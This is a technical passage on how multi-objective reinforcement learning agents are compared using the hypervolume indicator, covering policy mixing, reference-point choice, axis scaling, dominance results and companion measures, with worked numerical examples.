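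Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller example. A spaceship has to deliver a shipment and return with the payment, and can choose a slow safe route, a faster risky one or a teleporter on each leg. One policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. It lies in a dent, so weighted sums miss it. A second policy succeeds 85 per cent of the time and takes 8.5 units, and a third always succeeds but takes 22. Using the second in 65 per cent of episodes and the third in 35 per cent gives

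- success: 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 100 = 90.25 per cent
- time: 0.65 × 8.5 + 0.35 × 22 = 13.2 units.

On average, the mixture beats the first policy on both measures.

The 2014 survey advises mixing only policies that are neighbours on the outer edge of the front, because a line between distant points can pass below better policies. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), another survey, explains that the agent should switch policies between episodes, because switching partway through one is likely to make behaviour erratic. The user gets the intended average only over many episodes.

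Mixing is acceptable if the behavioural constraint applies only to the total or average. If the constraint applies to each episode, mixing is acceptable only when both policies keep to it every time. The delivery robot Q could average exactly 10, its cost limit, by using its cautious setting (cost 5) in four episodes out of five and its bold one (cost 30) in the rest, but about one episode in five would break the limit. A moral rule raises the same difficulty, because an agent that lies in every fifth conversation has broken a rule against lying.

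Mixing policies can also fail to produce the style a user wants. Somebody who asks a humanoid to stoop probably doesn't want it to sometimes sprint and sometimes crawl. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be unethical. Röpke and colleagues note that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability.

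Mixing also increases the area under a front, because it replaces the staircase between points with straight lines that fill in the corners. A comparison should therefore allow mixing for every agent or for none.

### The number, spacing and range of settings

Two researchers can test the same agent and get different hypervolumes because they chose different settings. Suppose an agent's possible results lie on a straight line from a return of 0 and an adherence of 100 to a return of 100 and an adherence of 0. If the reference point is (0, 0), n evenly spaced points give a hypervolume of

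5,000 × (n − 2)/(n − 1).

Five points give 3,750 and eleven give 4,500, which is 20 per cent more from exactly the same agent.

The comparison by He and colleagues has this problem. MORLHF had five weightings, while MOC and the other two trained methods had eleven. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 10.22 and MORLHF's was 9.05. The extra points could explain some or all of MOC's 13 per cent lead. They are unlikely to explain its larger lead on humour and helpfulness, where MOC had 14.18 and MORLHF had 6.77. RiC also had eleven settings there and reached only 6.69.

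Comparing the methods with equal numbers of points ignores how much training each point requires. MORLHF needs a whole training run for each extra point, whereas MOC needs only some test prompts. A researcher can report two comparisons, one with equal numbers of points and one with as many points as each method can produce on the same training budget.

Evenly spaced weights don't guarantee evenly spaced results. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, trained language models to solve problems accurately with few calls to outside tools. They tried five weightings on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

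| Weight on accuracy | Weight on efficiency | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 78.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 78.7 | 1.1 |

Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced accuracy by 1.3. At this level of rounding, the 0.6 setting dominates 0.5 and 0.8 because it is more accurate than either and needs no more tool calls. That leaves three of the five settings on the front, with a wide gap between the points for 0.2 and 0.4. Adding a setting at 0.3 would probably be more informative than adding one at 0.7.

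The range of trade-off settings also affects the hypervolume. The front of invented humanoid policies in the first section had four points: (20, 95), (50, 80), (70, 40) and (90, 10). Measured from (0, 0), its hypervolume is 5,300. Without the two end points it is 4,800, or 9 per cent less. An agent whose settings include the extremes therefore has an advantage over one whose settings stop at 0.2 and 0.8, regardless of how well each learned.

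With all the weight on adherence, the humanoid scores the same whether it crawls or lies still. A very small weight on return would break the tie in favour of crawling.

### Equal training budgets

More settings usually mean less training for each. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with C-MORL on a simulated hopping robot. They varied the number of initial policies, which shared 1 million of a fixed total of 1.5 million training steps.

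| Initial policies | Total steps (millions) | Hypervolume (× 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.45 |

With eleven policies, each had only about 91,000 steps of initial training, and the hypervolume was 5 per cent lower than with six. Doubling the budget for six policies raised the hypervolume by 4 per cent. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they could change the result of a close comparison.

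A fair budget counts everything used to produce the front, including discarded training runs. A budget of "one million steps" could mean a million for one adjustable policy, a million for each of eleven policies, or a million shared among the eleven. The first and third involve the same amount of training, and the second involves eleven times as much.

### Points from checkpoints

Some papers plot checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, as if they were trade-off settings. In the tool-use study, Li and colleagues plot accuracy against tool efficiency for their method and its competitors. Every point on these fronts is a checkpoint from a different training step. They report that their method has a broader and smoother front than the others.

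A front built from the checkpoints of one training run describes how the run went, not the choices available to a user. Suppose the checkpoints score (30, 90), (60, 70) and (80, 50) on return and adherence. Measured from (0, 0), the three points have a hypervolume of 5,800. The final model alone has 80 × 50 = 4,000, so a user who receives only that model gets none of the remaining 1,800.

A developer could save all three checkpoints and offer them as a collection, which would make the front a real set of choices. But the user would still have no weight or limit to adjust between them. The comparison would also be unfair to a rival represented only by finished models, because a training run produces checkpoints without extra training. The five weightings in the MATH500 table are closer to a set of choices, although each needed its own training.

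### What a paper should report about its points

A reader can judge whether two fronts are comparable only if the paper gives the following for every method:

- how the method produces different trade-offs, and whether a user can change the trade-off after training
- the exact settings, including whether they cover both extremes
- the scores at every setting, with dominated results as well as those on the front
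- the number of trained models and the total training budget, including discarded runs
- whether each point is a finished policy or a checkpoint, and how the researcher selected it
- the number of test episodes and seeds behind each point
- whether the policies act at random during testing
- whether the front includes mixtures of policies and, if so, how often single episodes break the constraint.

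## Computing the hypervolume and choosing the reference point

The hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale of each axis, as well as on the points themselves. Changing either the reference point or the scale can change which agent ranks higher.

### The formula, and a method for two measures

Take results of the form (adherence, return), with higher scores better on both. Let S be the set of results and (p, q) the reference point. Each result (a, r) that beats the reference point on both measures spans a rectangle from (p, q) to (a, r). The hypervolume is the area of the union of these rectangles:

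HV(S) = area of ⋃ [p, a] × [q, r], over all such (a, r) in S.

With three or more measures, boxes replace the rectangles. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018) assume that higher scores are better in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) survey ways to compute the hypervolume in *The Hypervolume Indicator* and assume that lower scores are better, so their reference point lies above the results. Reversing the sign of every score, including those of the reference point, converts between the two conventions.

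For two measures, the easiest way to avoid counting overlaps twice is to cut the area into vertical strips:

1. Drop every result that fails to beat the reference point on both measures.
2. Drop every dominated result.
3. Sort the rest from lowest to highest adherence. Their returns then run from highest to lowest.
4. For each result, multiply its gain in adherence over the previous one by its return above the reference point. The first result's gain is over the reference point.
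5. Add up the products.

In symbols, with a₀ = p, the hypervolume is the sum of (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)(rᵢ − q).

Suppose agent A has two settings, with results (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), and agent B has one, with result (0.7, 0.6). No result dominates another. From (0, 0), the hypervolumes are:

- A: 0.5 × 0.8 + (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.52
- B: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

From (0.4, 0.4), they are:

- A: (0.5 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04
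- B: (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06

The order has reversed. A's more adherent setting has a return of 0.3, which is below the new reference point, so it no longer counts. (A program that skipped the first step would give this setting an area of −0.04 and A a total of 0.)

The reversal doesn't depend on losing that setting, though. If the reference point is (t, t) and t is at most 0.3, all three results count, and the hypervolumes are:

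- A: 0.52 − 1.7t + t²
- B: 0.42 − 1.3t + t²

A and B are equal at t = 0.25, and B is ahead for larger t. The 1.7 is the sum of A's best adherence and best return, 0.9 + 0.8, and the 1.3 is the same sum for B. Moving the reference point further from the results therefore adds more area for A than for B, even though A's two best scores come from different settings.

The size of the lead also depends on the reference point. A leads by 24 per cent when the reference point is (0, 0) but by only 3.6 per cent when it is (−10, −10), where the hypervolumes are 117.52 and 113.42. A percentage lead means little unless the paper also states the reference point.

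### Common rules for the reference point

Researchers use several rules, and these disagree about A and B.

| Rule | Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on each measure | (0, 0) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Worst value seen on each measure | (0.5, 0.3) | 0 | 0.06 |
| A tenth of the range beyond the nadir point | (0.46, 0.25) | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| One unit beyond the worst value seen | (−0.5, −0.7) | 1.90 | 1.56 |

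Zero is a sensible reference value for a measure if it is the worst possible score. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses zero for accuracies for this reason. On one dataset, the first measure is a prediction error with no upper limit, and the paper uses 0.5, close to the largest error in the experiment. Zero also works for adherence measured as a share of timesteps, but often not for return, since an agent that crashes repeatedly may collect a large negative total.

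Researchers can set the reference point at the worst possible score before running anything, and no agent can fall outside it. But this point may be far from all the results. If every agent's adherence is between 0.95 and 0.96 and the reference point is at zero, differences in adherence change the area by about 1 per cent, so return decides the ranking almost alone. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, gives a more extreme example with two errors to minimise. One ranges from 0 to 0.00001 and the other from 0 to 1, with the reference point at 1.1 on both. A result in the best 1 per cent on the narrow measure leaves the hypervolume almost unchanged, while one in the best 1 per cent on the wide measure can multiply it by 10.9. Watanabe concludes that the reference point should be close to the results.

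The closest option sets the reference point at the worst values seen. *Multi-objective optimization of energy consumption and execution time* (2023) suggests taking the worst value on each measure across all the fronts being compared. *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) uses the worst sampled point when the true front is unknown. When it is known, the paper uses the nadir point, which combines the worst value on each measure along that front.

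The drawback of this rule is that a result with the worst value on either measure lies on the edge of the counted region and adds no area. Such results often come from the extreme settings that a user who cares mainly about return or mainly about adherence would want. A has a hypervolume of zero under this rule, because one of its two settings has the lowest adherence in the comparison and the other has the lowest return.

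For this reason, many researchers place the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a common version for a measure to maximise:

reference value = min − (max − min)/10,

where min and max are the lowest and highest values on the front. The extreme settings then add some area, but often less than the others. Another version multiplies the nadir point by 1.1. That works for positive costs, but for a positive score to maximise it moves the reference point in the wrong direction, from 100 to 110 for example.

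*Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) also mentions a margin of one unit. This margin is negligible for a return in the thousands but as large as the whole scale for an adherence between 0 and 1, which is why A is ahead again in the last row of the table.

### Agents that fall outside the reference point

If every result from an agent is worse than the reference point on at least one measure, the agent's hypervolume is zero, no matter how far the results fall short. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, met this problem with agents that control 197 cavities in a simulated particle accelerator. The agents had to reach a target energy while keeping down heat and the number of emergency shutdowns. A standard agent, TD3, had a hypervolume of zero with the researchers' original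 reference point.

Colen and colleagues therefore chose new bounds, with a reference point of 2,800 watts and 5.5 shutdowns an hour. They report hypervolume as a percentage of the area between the reference point and an ideal point. Under the new bounds, TD3 scored 36.34% and their best method scored 60.42%. They also rescored an agent from earlier work, which got 77.79%. The new scores give readers more information than a zero would, but choosing bounds after seeing the results lets researchers pick flattering ones. Rescoring the earlier agent makes the change easier to judge.

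Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, found the same difficulty with the nadir rule when they compared four algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables. The usual practice is to pool the results of all the algorithms and use the nadir point of the combined front as the reference point. A weak algorithm may have no results on that front, and its results may fall well outside the region the front defines. On some large problems, only the best algorithm would have had a hypervolume above zero under this rule.

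They proposed generating solutions at random, finding the front of those solutions, and placing the reference point a tenth of the front's range beyond its nadir point. In reinforcement learning, a policy that acts at random could supply the baseline. However, some trained agents could still fall beyond the reference point. For example, a robot that moves at random may barely leave its starting position and so incur little cost, which would leave a reckless trained agent outside. A random baseline can also be far from the good results, which brings back the problem of a distant reference point.

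### Adding a method can reorder the others

A reference point calculated from all the compared methods can move when a researcher adds another. Suppose agent C, with results (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), joins A and B. Under the worst-value rule, the reference point moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.1).

| Agent | Hypervolume without C | Hypervolume with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.30 |
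| C | – | 0 |

A now ranks above B, although neither has changed. Adding C reversed the ranking, even though C's own hypervolume is zero. Dropping a weak baseline from a table can also reverse a ranking.

Readers can't compare hypervolumes from two papers unless both used the same reference point and the same scales. If a paper publishes its data points, anyone can recalculate the hypervolume from a common reference point. Researchers can avoid mismatched reference points by basing them on the task definition or on a baseline that doesn't change with the methods being compared.

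### Stretching and bending the axes

Return might run from 0 to 5,000 on one task and from −200 to 0 on another, so researchers often rescale both return and adherence to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying one measure by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio between two agents' hypervolumes, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. For example, expressing adherence as a percentage instead of a fraction changes the hypervolumes of A and B from 0.52 and 0.42 to 52 and 42. Adding a constant to every score and to the reference point leaves the hypervolumes unchanged.

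Yet de las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that how researchers normalise returns can greatly affect the hypervolume. This can happen when the reference point does not move with the scores. Suppose a researcher rescales the results of A and B so that the lowest value on each measure becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then measures the hypervolume from (0, 0). A's results become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its hypervolume is zero. The researcher has in effect used the worst value seen on each measure as the reference point, which is (0.5, 0.3) on the original scale. A paper that reports "normalised scores, reference point zero" therefore also needs to state which original values became zero.

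Bending an axis is a different matter. Compare two results, (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), from a reference point of (0, 0):

| Adherence scale | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Squared | 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288 |

The second result is 7 per cent ahead on the original scale, but the first is 41 per cent ahead after squaring adherence. Squaring widens the gaps between high adherence scores and narrows the gaps between low ones. A much smaller exponent, 1.16, is also enough to reverse the order.

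Squaring the adherence scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change which results dominate others. An agent whose front dominates another's will have the larger hypervolume on either scale.

This matters particularly for adherence, which rarely has a natural scale. If a humanoid crawls in 90 per cent of timesteps, a researcher could score its adherence as 0.9. The researcher could instead use the fraction of pairs of timesteps in which it crawls in both, which is 0.9² = 0.81 if lapses are independent of one another. Both scores are reasonable. A researcher could also turn a cost C into an adherence of −C or of 1/(1 + C), and a learned scorer may give either a raw score or a probability. These alternatives rank policies in the same order but space them differently. A researcher can recalculate the hypervolume on two or three plausible scales, and if the hypervolume ranking changes,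 it depends on a choice of scale that the task does not determine.

### Which points give the largest hypervolume

Hypervolume also depends on where the points lie along a front. Auger and colleagues studied which n points on a known front give the largest hypervolume. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether hypervolume favoured convex regions of the front, favoured its ends, or led to a good spread.

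Auger and colleagues proved that the points that maximise hypervolume are evenly spaced on a straight front. On curved fronts, they found that the spacing depends only on the slope as the number of points grows. The number of points per unit of adherence is proportional to the square root of the front's steepness, so the points are twice as dense where return falls four times as fast.

Between two neighbouring points, the staircase misses a roughly triangular piece of the area under the front, about half the gap in adherence times the drop in return. On a steep stretch the drop is larger, so the same gap misses more area and closer spacing helps more.

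The reference point determines whether the set of points with the largest hypervolume includes the two ends of the front. For example, two different sets of four evenly spaced points can represent a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

| Adherence of the four points | From (0, 0) | From (−1/3, −1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.333 | 1.111 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.400 | 1.044 |

The nadir point of this front is (0, 0). If it is used as the reference point, the end points of the front add no area, so the set without them has a hypervolume 20 per cent larger than the set with them. With the more distant reference point, the set with the end points has a hypervolume 6 per cent larger.

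Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021), in *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions*, show that on a straight front scaled to run from 0 to 1, the n points with the largest hypervolume include both ends if the reference point is at least 1/(n − 1) beyond the nadir point on each measure. At exactly that distance, every point in an evenly spaced set adds the same area. Ishibuchi and others had earlier proposed this distance as a rule. It gives a margin of a tenth of the range for eleven points, the same as in the formula above, and a quarter for five. If five evenly spaced points had a margin of only a tenth, each end point would add an area of 0.025 and each of the others 0.0625.

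De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe hypervolume as biased towards central regions. This description fits the case where the reference point is the nadir point. Measured from (0, 0), a single point in the middle of the straight front covers an area of 0.25, while one at an adherence of 0.9 covers only 0.09. A distant reference point has the opposite effect, because it adds the most area for agents whose best scores on each measure are highest.

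On some fronts, no reference point is far enough away to bring the ends into the best set. Auger and colleagues showed that this happens when giving up a very small amount on one measure brings a disproportionate gain on the other. On a quarter-circle front that bulges outwards, for example, adherence is 1 and return is 0 at one end, but giving up 0.005 of adherence raises return to about 0.1. A point slightly inside the end therefore always adds more area than the end. Few users would object to that exchange if adherence is a goal, but a user with a strict rule might need the end point. For fronts where some reference point works, *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012) shows that one slightly beyond the nadir point is enough as the number of points tends to infinity.

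Friedrich and colleagues examined how these choices affect coverage of the front. They took a straight front from (1, 2) to (2, 1) and found the set of ten points on it with the largest hypervolume. They then calculated the smallest factor by which the ten points must be multiplied for every point on the front to be matched on both measures by at least one of them, with a factor of 1 meaning perfect coverage.

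| Reference point | Factor |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), the nadir point | 1.048 |
| (0.968, 0.968) | 1.033 |
| (0.889, 0.889) or further away | 1.038 |

The best possible factor for ten points is 1.033, so a small margin beyond the nadir point gave the best coverage here. The differences are small, and the calculation requires a known front. Friedrich and colleagues also note that a hypervolume alone does not show how well a set of points approximates the front.

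### Three or more measures

Some of these results no longer hold with a third measure. Shang and colleagues give an example in which two measures rise and fall together and the third conflicts with both. Their front has three evenly spaced points, (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0), and the reference point is −0.5 on each measure. The points contribute 0.125, 0.375 and 0.625 to the hypervolume, so the last contributes five times as much as the first.

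The same could happen to a researcher who scores a crawling humanoid on return, head height and chest height. The two heights measure nearly the same thing, so adherence in effect counts twice, and settings that favour crawling add more volume. Leaving out one of the heights could change which agent has the larger hypervolume.

Extra measures also make the calculation slower. For three measures, a program can sort the points by the third measure and cut the volume into horizontal slices. The volume of each slice is its thickness times its area, which the two-measure method gives. If the program repeats this slicing for every further measure, the number of steps grows roughly as nᵈ⁻¹ for n points and d measures.

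Guerreiro and colleagues describe faster methods. For a front of n points, the best take about n log n steps with three measures, and the fastest available program for four measures takes about n². With d measures, where d is at least four, the best theoretical method takes roughly n^(d/3) steps, but they found no available implementation. They don't expect any exact method to remain efficient as the number of measures grows without limit. With many measures, researchers can instead estimate the volume by drawing random points in a box that contains it and measuring the share that the front dominates. With one return and one adherence score, computing the hypervolume for a front of eleven settings takes only a sort and eleven multiplications.

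## What follows from a larger hypervolume

If one agent's front has a larger hypervolume than another's, measured from the same reference point, we can conclude only that the second front doesn't dominate the first. Researchers often call the first agent better, which is a stronger claim.

### The one firm implication

Call one result a match for another if it is at least as good on both measures. Front A dominates front B if every result of B has a match in A and at least one result of A has no match in B. (The second condition excludes identical fronts.) A then has the larger hypervolume, for the following reasons:

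1. The rectangle under each result of B lies inside the rectangle under its match in A. A's region therefore contains B's, and its area is at least as large.
2. Take a result of A that has no match in B. Every result of B falls short of it on return or adherence. B has a finite number of results, so the smallest of these shortfalls is some positive amount d.
3. Draw a small square with its top right-hand corner at that result of A and with sides shorter than d. The square lies in A's region, but no rectangle of B reaches into it. A's area is therefore strictly larger.

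The last step works only if the unmatched result beats the reference point on both measures. Otherwise the result adds no area, and the two hypervolumes can be equal.

If A has the larger hypervolume, B cannot dominate A, because dominating A would give B the larger hypervolume. Either A dominates B or neither dominates the other, and a researcher can't tell which from the hypervolumes alone.

Neither of the agents A and B from the previous section dominates the other. Written as (adherence, return), A's results are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), and B's only result is (0.7, 0.6). A has the larger hypervolume from (0, 0), at 0.52 to B's 0.42, but neither of A's results is at least as good as B's on both objectives. A researcher can detect this from the hypervolumes alone by trying a second reference point. Just above (0.25, 0.25), where all three results still count, B has the larger hypervolume.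 A dominating front would have the larger hypervolume from both points, so the reversal proves that neither front dominates.

A large lead in hypervolume is no more proof of dominance than a small one. A single setting at (0.9, 0.9) has 85 times the hypervolume of one at (0.95, 0.01), but only the second is useful to someone who requires an adherence of 0.95. A setting at (0.9, 0.9) does dominate one at (0.9, 0.89), though its hypervolume is only about 1 per cent larger.

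Even dominance doesn't guarantee that every user prefers A, because the points on a front are averages. Röpke gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. The first treatment is equally likely to score 1 for effectiveness and 0 for comfort or the reverse, so it averages 0.5 on each. The second always scores 0.45 on each, so the first dominates it on averages. But if the patient's utility is effectiveness multiplied by comfort, the first treatment always gives a utility of 0 and the second gives about 0.2.

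### What any single number can establish

In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved that no single-number measure of a front, including hypervolume, and no finite list of such measures can determine for every pair of fronts whether one dominates the other.

Their proof starts from a downward-sloping line, like the straight fronts in the previous section. No point on the line dominates another, so any set of points on it is a possible front. If a list of k measures could always detect dominance, any two different fronts on the line would differ on at least one measure. But there are more sets of points on a line than lists of k numbers, in the sense that one infinity can be larger than another. Some different fronts must therefore have identical scores on all k measures, which is a contradiction.

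That argument holds only if fronts can be of unlimited size, and an agent tested at eleven settings has at most eleven points. For fronts with a maximum size, Zitzler and colleagues construct a single number that can be used to tell whether one front dominates another. They interleave the decimal digits of all the scores, so the whole front can be recovered from the number. This number is useless as a performance measure because the difference between two such numbers means nothing.

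A second theorem covers measures that work more like ordinary scores, where one result weakly dominates another exactly when it scores at least as well on every measure in the list. The list must then contain at least as many measures as there are objectives, even if each front has only one point. One number isn't enough for return and adherence because it always ranks or ties two results, while a result with more return and one with more adherence have no order under dominance.

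A single number that reflects every case of dominance can show at most that one front is not worse than another. Hypervolume was the only measure Zitzler and colleagues knew of that did this for all pairs, and in 2021 Guerreiro and colleagues still described the property as unique to hypervolume-based measures.

Many other measures guarantee less than hypervolume does. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) mentions the number of points on the front as another possible measure, but one excellent result can dominate ten poor ones. Knowles and Corne (2002), in *On metrics for comparing nondominated sets*, compared several published measures against formal definitions of when one set of results outperforms another. According to Zitzler and colleagues, that paper and Knowles's doctoral thesis showed that about a third of the measures examined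 complied with none of these definitions.

There is an exception when researchers know the true front, as they do for Deep Sea Treasure. If A's hypervolume equals that of the true front and B's is smaller, A has found the whole true front and B has not, so A dominates B. (This again assumes that every point on the true front beats the reference point.)

### Hypervolume as the share of demands an agent can meet

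Although a larger hypervolume doesn't establish dominance, it does have a fairly concrete meaning. Suppose a user demands an adherence of at least x and a return of at least y. An agent can meet the demand if one of its settings reaches both minimums, which is the same as saying that the point (x, y) lies in the region the front dominates. Let demands be equally likely to fall anywhere in a box from the reference point (p, q) to an upper corner (P, Q) that no result exceeds. Then

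chance that some setting meets the demand = hypervolume / [(P − p) × (Q − q)].

A can meet 52 per cent of the demands in a box from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and B can meet 42 per cent. The percentages Colen and colleagues reported for their particle accelerator have the same meaning, so their best method could meet about 60 per cent of the demands on heat and shutdowns between their reference point and their ideal point.

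The gap of ten percentage points between A and B is a net figure:

| Agents that can meet the demand | Share of demands (%) |
|---|---|
| Both | 36 |
| Only A | 16 |
| Only B | 6 |
| Neither | 42 |

Zitzler and colleagues discuss a binary version of hypervolume, which measures the area that one front covers and the other doesn't. The figures in the two middle rows, 16 and 6, are its values for A and B. If all the results beat the reference point, A dominates B exactly when the "only A" area is positive and the "only B" area is zero. Here the "only B" area is 6 per cent, so A doesn't dominate B. Papers could easily report both areas, though comparing n agents would take n(n − 1) numbers instead of n.

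The same approach shows how much each setting contributes. A's settings cover 27 and 40 per cent of the box on their own, but 15 per cent lies under both, so together they cover 52 per cent. *A portfolio approach to massively parallel Bayesian optimization* (2021) treats each solution as a financial asset whose expected gain is the fraction of the box it covers, and calculates the covariance of two assets from their overlap. A setting that closely resembles an existing one adds little, because it mostly meets demands that the agent could already meet.

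### What the reading assumes about users

The formula describes users who have a hard minimum for each measure and gain nothing when an agent exceeds it. It assumes that all combinations of minimums are equally common, including trivial ones such as 0.05 on both measures and probably impossible ones such as 0.95 on both. Under this assumption, users who insist on strict adherence are no more tolerant of a low return than other users. The formula also assumes that users can find a setting that meets both minimums.

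Different assumptions can reverse the ranking. Suppose every user demands an adherence between 0.5 and 0.7, while demands for return still range evenly from 0 to 1. A's second setting has an adherence of only 0.5, so A has to use its first setting, which meets 30 per cent of demands, while B can meet 60 per cent.

A user with one fixed demand doesn't need an average. If the demand is an adherence of 0.6 and a return of 0.5, B meets it and A doesn't, despite A's larger hypervolume. A can satisfy more of the other possible users, but that doesn't help this one. A user who wants the most return within a fixed limit, as with the delivery robots, doesn't need an average either.

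If a researcher has some idea of which demands are likely, a weighted hypervolume can take this into account:

weighted hypervolume = ∫∫ w(x, y) dx dy, over the region the front dominates.

The weight w(x, y) is larger where demands are more common. If w is a probability density, the weighted hypervolume is the probability that the agent can meet a demand drawn from that density. *Directed Multiobjective Optimization Based on the Weighted Hypervolume Indicator* uses such weights to steer a search towards the solutions a user prefers.

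Zero weights are risky because improvements in the part of the box where the weight is zero add nothing to the hypervolume, so a front that dominates another may only tie with it. *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) raises the same problem for a related generalisation of hypervolume.

Researchers could also collect a list of real demands and count how many each agent meets. This count is closely related to hypervolume. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca show that hypervolume and another measure, the covered fraction, both depend on how much of a reference set a front attains, and the list of demands would replace the box as that set. Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva (2014) extend the approach to groups. Each member rates the desirability of different scores from 0 to 1, and the measure is the probability that a short list contains an option acceptable to everyone.

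Hypervolume can also be written as an expected utility, as both *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) explain. Suppose each user wants adherence and return to rise above the reference point in a fixed ratio, which gives a direction on the plot at an angle θ. Let ρ(θ) be the distance from the reference point to the edge of the dominated region in that direction. For two measures,

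hypervolume = (π/4) × average of ρ(θ)², with θ spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees.

So a larger hypervolume also means a higher average utility for users whose utility is the square of this distance. Few people probably have such preferences, since they would have to value an agent four times as much if it got twice as far in the desired direction.

### The case for hypervolume

Hypervolume is still a reasonable choice because a front that dominates another never has a smaller hypervolume. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Zhao and Nikolaidis, 2025) relies on this property when it uses gains in hypervolume to guide a search for video-game maps. A search that accepts only gains in hypervolume can't replace a front with a dominated one.

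Hypervolume also combines several qualities that other measures treat separately. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) describes it as covering all four aspects of a front's quality: closeness to the true front, spread, evenness and number of points. According to the paper, it is a good choice for users who prefer "knee points", where a small gain on one measure would mean a large loss on the other.

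Hypervolume's most practical advantage in reinforcement learning may be that it doesn't require the true Pareto front. Hernández and Santana (2025), in *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems*, report it alongside two measures that do require the true front. Generational distance is the average distance from an agent's results to the true front, and inverted generational distance is the average distance from the true front to the agent's results. When the true front is unknown, researchers need a substitute to calculate these distances. Röpke, for example, pools the final fronts of every method over all runs, so the substitute depends on which methods are compared.

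Generational distance can also contradict dominance. If an agent with one result very close to the true front gains a second result that is further away but not dominated, its new front dominates its old one, but its average distance to the true front gets worse.

### Four companion measures

Guerreiro and colleagues point out that every such measure has built-in preferences, and that knowing them allows a more conscious choice. The table below gives four measures that can accompany hypervolume. In the formulas, a is adherence, r is return and n is the number of points on the front.

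| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | average, over weights w from 0 to 1, of the largest w × a + (1 − w) × r on the front | How well does the front serve users who add up the two measures with different weights? |
| Distance to the ideal point (a*, r*) | smallest √[(a* − a)² + (r* − r)²] on the front | How close does any one setting come to the best of both? |
| Sparsity | [sum of squared gaps in a + sum of squared gaps in r] / (n − 1) | How far apart are neighbouring points? |
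| Smallest shift from A to B | smallest s such that adding s to both scores of every result of A gives every result of B a match | How far is A from matching everything B offers? |

Higher is better for expected utility. Lower is better for distance and shift, and usually for sparsity.

Expected utility and distance to the ideal point can both rank agents differently from hypervolume. For example, agent M has two settings, (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), and agent N has three, (1, 0.1), (0.65, 0.65) and (0.1, 1). The reference point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1).

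| Measure | M | N | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.55 | 0.49 | M |
| Expected utility | 0.73 | 0.79 | N |
| Distance to the ideal point | 0.54 | 0.49 | N |

With M, users who put at least half the weight on adherence choose (0.8, 0.5). Its value rises from 0.65 for a user with equal weights to 0.8 for one who cares only about adherence, for an average of 0.725. By symmetry, the average is the same for the other half of users, so M's expected utility is 0.725. With N, users with nearly equal weights choose the middle setting and get 0.65. Once the weight on adherence passes about 0.61, the setting at (1, 0.1) is better, and its value rises from 0.65 to 1 as that weight increases to 1. N's expected utility over all users is 0.786.

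N's extreme settings are valuable to users who care almost entirely about one measure, but they add only thin strips to the area. N is also closer to the ideal point, because its middle setting balances the two measures better than either of M's does.

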